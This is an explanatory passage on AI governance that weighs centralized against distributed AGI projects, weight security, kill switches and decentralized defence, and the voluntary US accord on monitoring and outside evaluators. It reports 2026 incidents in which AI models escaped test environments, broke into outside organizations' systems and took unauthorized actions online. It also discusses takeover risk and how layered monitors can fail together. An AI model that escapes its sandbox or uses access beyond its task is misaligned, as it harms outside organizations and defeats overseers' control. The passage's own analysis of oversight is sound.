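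The first formula favours several projects when one success is enough. If each of five projects had an independent 20% chance of finding a reliable way to align AI with its makers' intentions, there would be a 67% chance that at least one would find it. But a project that found the method would have to share it and the others would have to use it, and companies have commercial reasons to keep valuable methods secret.

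The effect of centralization on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling Western computing power might give the United States a longer lead, which it could use to slow down when AI became most dangerous. But China might centralize in response, and a large project might become bureaucratic and slow. A government that had justified the project as a way to beat China would also find it politically hard to pause.

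Hadshar and Davidson are more confident that centralizing would concentrate power. Without competitors, a project would have no commercial reason to sell access to its best systems, and it would probably work very closely with the US government. Fewer outside experts could notice if somebody had given the AI secret loyalties, meaning hidden biases towards a small group's interests. The founders could require the project to let many companies adapt and sell its models, but a powerful project could drop such a rule much more easily than a company can stop competing for customers.

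One project should be easier to guard because it would have fewer systems to protect and more money to spend on each. If thieves had an independent 20% chance of stealing the model weights from each of three projects, they would have a 49% chance of getting at least one set. Centralizing would make theft more likely only if their chance against a single project were higher than 49%. That is possible, because a single project would be a more valuable target and might attract more serious attacks earlier. A very large project would also have more staff and buildings to protect. Hadshar and Davidson think centralizing is more likely to keep the weights from weaker thieves than from China, which has the skill and a strong motive to steal them.

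They conclude that it is "very unclear" whether centralizing would be good or bad, but their best guess is that it would probably be bad on balance because it would concentrate power.

Someone who worries more about misaligned AI can object that this guess depends on a low risk of takeover. Hadshar and Davidson acknowledge that their estimate of the risk of doom from misalignment, below 10%, is lower than many people's, and that they have not modelled how this risk trades off against the risk from concentrated power. In the invented example, distributed control loses its advantage once its takeover risk passes 14.4%, so a person who put that risk at 20% could accept everything Hadshar and Davidson say about coups and still want a single project. Forecasts of AI catastrophe differ too much to settle the disagreement.

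Both options also share a weakness, which is that doing either well depends on the US government. A government that cannot regulate five companies would probably be bad at running a monopoly. Hadshar and Davidson think the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement matters much more than the number of projects. They suggest mixed designs, such as a central project that only trains and tests base models, which companies then adapt and sell. Another possibility is to keep several projects but require them to get a central body's approval before training much more capable AI.

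A world that starts with several AGI projects might end up with only one. Some companies will drop out as training becomes more expensive, though Hadshar and Davidson point out that a second project can still be profitable if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train. They are more worried that the leader will automate AI research and pull so far ahead that nobody can check its power. To prevent this, a government could require the leader to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one. Rivals would then be strong enough to block a seizure of power, but dangerous models would be in more hands, so more misuse and more chances of takeover would offset part of the gain against tyranny.

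### Checks inside an international project

If the leader pulls far ahead, the only checks left may be those inside its own project. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers what would happen if AGI quickly led to superintelligence. The first project to build it might become a de facto world government, even if nobody had planned this. Its board would choose the AI's rules and have the final say where those rules were unclear.

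A private company is the least likely to get this far, because its own government could take it over first. Only foreign governments could restrain a national project. They could threaten war or withhold parts for making chips, but these measures would be less effective against a coalition that included the whole chip supply chain. A coalition is therefore more likely to end up governing the world, but less likely to become an autocracy, since its members can oppose any one of them that turns authoritarian. The note claims that this scenario makes a multinational project more attractive, but does not reach an overall verdict.

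MacAskill goes further in the Forethought working note that proposes a project modelled on Intelsat. He tentatively considers an international project the most desirable of the feasible options. He thinks a monopoly could slow down while AI was improving fastest, and that even a pause of a few months then could be hugely valuable. It could also ban particularly dangerous uses and speed up less military ones. He expects a coalition of democracies to resist dictatorship better than one democracy would, partly because each country would fear losing power to the others and insist on checks.

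Besides the two-thirds vote, his draft treaty requires two-thirds of the founding members to agree to a major decision, so the United States would need at least five of its eight allies. The allies would hold only 15% of the vote between them, bringing the founders' total to 67%, so if one typical ally refused, the United States would need votes from outside the founding group.

Both failure formulas apply to the plan to divide the encrypted model weights among the nine founders. Suppose a thief has an independent 10% chance of stealing each founder's part, and each founder has a 10% chance of losing its part or refusing to hand it over. If all nine parts are needed to rebuild the model, the thief has a one-in-a-billion chance of success, but the project has a 61% chance of losing its own model. MacAskill suggests Shamir's secret sharing, which lets the founders require fewer parts. If any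 five are enough, the chances of theft and loss are both about 0.09%.

These figures assume nine separate security systems. If every founder bought the same system, a single flaw could expose all the parts. Dividing the weights also protects only the stored copy, because a data centre normally has to reassemble them to run the model.

The kill switches involve a similar trade-off. If any of the nine founders can shut down the project's data centres, a dangerous AI survives only if all of them fail to act. But one frightened or hostile government can also stop the project when nothing is wrong. If each founder had a 2% chance of doing so in a given year, the chance of at least one needless shutdown that year would be 17%. The founders might therefore require several governments to agree, but that would slow a shutdown in a real emergency.

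MacAskill says in a footnote that he has become more hesitant about the idea since writing the note. He now thinks it more likely that AI will improve its own software only relatively modestly, and that ordinary commercial incentives will be enough to solve alignment. If he is right on both points, separate companies would be less dangerous, and other governments would have more time to respond to any one that pulled ahead.

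### Decentralized defence

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, would rather make society hard to attack than put one authority in charge of protecting it. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he proposes "d/acc" (defensive or decentralized acceleration), which means speeding up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, such as secure software and air filtration against pandemics. He argues that people are freer where defence is easy because they do not need a powerful protector, citing mountainous Switzerland as an example.

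Good defences can change how the risk is calculated. Every new project adds to the danger if one rogue AI is enough for a takeover, but if other people's AI systems can stop it, a takeover also requires the defenders to fail. Suppose each of five projects has a 5% chance of producing a rogue AI, and defenders stop 80% of rogue AIs. Each project then has a 1% chance of causing a takeover, and the combined risk is 4.9%, slightly less than the 5% risk from a single project with no defenders.

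Nobody knows whether defenders could do that well. Some weapons may favour attackers however much people invest in defence, and a filter or vaccine helps only if people have it before the attack. Defenders who all rely on the same few AI models would also share those models' weaknesses, since a trick that works on one copy of a model will probably work on the others.

Buterin does not rule out central measures. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), he considers a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two in an emergency. Large AI chips would need fresh signatures every week from several international bodies, which could not authorize one owner's chips without authorizing everyone's. This would stop officials from favouring their own country's project. But every project would depend on the same signing system, so a mistake in it or a successful attack on it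 could shut them all down.

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations during tests. Meta and Google later confirmed similar incidents, and OpenAI described further incidents involving its own models at two outside testing partners.

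Many of these cases involved the same contractor, Irregular, an Israeli start-up that tests how good AI models are at hacking by giving them simulated targets. Engadget's *Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service* (2026) reports that a misconfiguration at Irregular gave Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Meta's models access to the internet. Google's case came out in September. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular has confirmed that all four companies' disclosures concerned the same issue.

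This looks like a common-cause failure. If each of the four companies had an independent 5% chance of such an incident, the chance of all four having one would be 1 in 160,000. A shared contractor is a much better explanation. Constantin argues that because the incidents came from one badly configured test environment, they are evidence about how companies manage their suppliers, whereas four companies separately losing control of their models would be evidence about the models.

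Models from four developers broke into systems that were not part of the test. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* (2026) describes the cases as "not materially separate incidents". Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, disagreed, telling The Record that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident". Irregular's mistake explains why the models could reach real systems, but not everything they did there.

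That similarity could have an innocent explanation. OpenAI said its models' instructions described the exercise as a simulation, so a model that attacked a real system may have treated the attack as part of its assigned task. But the similarity could also come from a second common cause, if the companies' training methods give their models the same tendency to take whatever route leads to success. The published accounts do not establish which explanation is right.

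Irregular was not involved in every incident. ComplexDiscovery points out that the Hugging Face breach began in OpenAI's own test environment, and that a different company was running the test in an incident with a model called Kimi. Digital Trends' *Meta confirms its AI hacked another company’s system* (2026) reports tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which agents from OpenAI and Anthropic took unauthorized actions online 19 times in 122 runs. Replacing one contractor would therefore not have solved the whole problem.

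The disclosures partly support the idea that rivals check each other. Anthropic published its review soon after OpenAI's announcement and urged other companies to do the same. A national project working in secret might never have told the public. But the check was slow. Constantin reports that Irregular told the developers in late July, and that the public learned about the four companies one by one over the next seven weeks. Meta confirmed its case after journalists wrote about it.

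None of this gives a value of p for existential catastrophe. The models broke into a handful of organizations, which could recover, and nothing in these accounts suggests that the models were trying to take power from humanity. A world with a 10% risk of catastrophe in 2026 would have had a 90% chance of surviving the year, perhaps after incidents much like these. The cases also cannot show how a single project would have done, because there wasn't one to compare. Centralizing would have removed the failures between companies and their contractor only if the project had done its own testing well, and the Hugging Face breach shows that a company can also fail in its own test environment.

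The testing accidents are better evidence about independence. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were not four separate safeguards against this kind of accident, because all four relied on one supplier. The companies could share a larger or smaller fraction of existential risk than of testing accidents.

### Separate firms under a voluntary accord

At the end of 2026, control of advanced AI in the United States is loosely distributed. Several companies build the most capable systems, and the federal government asks them to follow common safety practices without owning the companies or requiring a licence. In June, President Trump ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine advanced models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). On 29 September, he and the leaders of six technology companies signed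 the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes four layers of control in the accord. Each company monitors its models during training and use, and an internal team checks that the monitoring works. An outside auditor assesses both the monitoring and the internal checks, and an independent committee of the board reads the audits and makes sure the company fixes any problems. The controls cannot be formally enforced, though Trump called the accord "morally binding".

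The four layers can fail together because the same company runs the monitoring, employs the internal team and hires the auditor, and the board committee depends on what the others report. If a dangerous model got through only when all four layers missed the problem, and each missed it 20% of the time independently, the model would get through 0.16% of the time. If half of each layer's failures came from one shared cause, such as pressure to release a model before a competitor does, it would get through about 10% of the time.

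After officials met the companies in early December, Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that the companies had agreed to form the accord's internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and their board committees "will aim" to meet by the same date. These are commitments to set up the checks, so they are not yet evidence that the checks work.

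Other parts of the government have started to apply existing law. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices, and a new federal Super Intelligence Force is considering how liability laws might apply to them. California has sued OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", an allegation OpenAI can contest in court. Several agencies with separate powers are less likely to all make a given mistake than a single regulator is, but they mostly act after something has gone wrong.

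Government review before release could itself become a common cause of failure. If officials examined every company's models with the same flawed test, they might approve the same danger several times. Outsiders would have trouble noticing, because the government has not published its method. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asks the government to publish it and argues that the public must be able to oversee the reviewers.

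The companies have also begun to let in outside evaluators. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving employee-like access to METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, and that METR would publish its risk assessments. SecureBio and Accenture also work with Anthropic as evaluators. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

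OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September to match Anthropic's offer. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that their access falls short of that promise. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can decide which staff Apollo may speak to and can withhold information for security or commercial reasons. However, according to Mowshowitz, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential material but not to hide an unfavourable finding, and Apollo can explain how any removal affects its conclusions.

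*Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum with more than 100 signatories, asks every leading company to use several evaluation organizations with different expertise and to let them publish their disagreements. This is good advice if evaluators have different blind spots, but OpenAI's four evaluators mostly have different jobs. For example, Goodfire studies what happens inside models during training, while Transluce looks for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. If Goodfire misses something in its area, the other three may not be looking there.

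METR now works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, which lets it compare them but also means that its mistakes and security failures could affect both. In August, METR (2026) disclosed that an independent researcher had found and reported a flaw in one of its public tools that could have exposed unpublished evaluation data, including some from sensitive models. Evaluators may also share the weaknesses of the AI they use. Researchers who investigated the Hugging Face breach had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which the researchers said had worse judgement than people. If several evaluators used the same model for such analysis, they could all miss the same thing.

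Outside access has already produced information that a company might not have published on its own. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's staff disagreed about some of the details, and Anthropic's redactions limited what they could publish.

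While METR was doing this work, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. METR's estimate shows how fast a company that says it worries about racing had been moving. It does not show that companies ignored his appeal, because most of the year METR measured came before it. Hadshar and Davidson's case for several projects relies partly on governments being able to restrain such races, but the accord gives the US government no power to make a company slow down.
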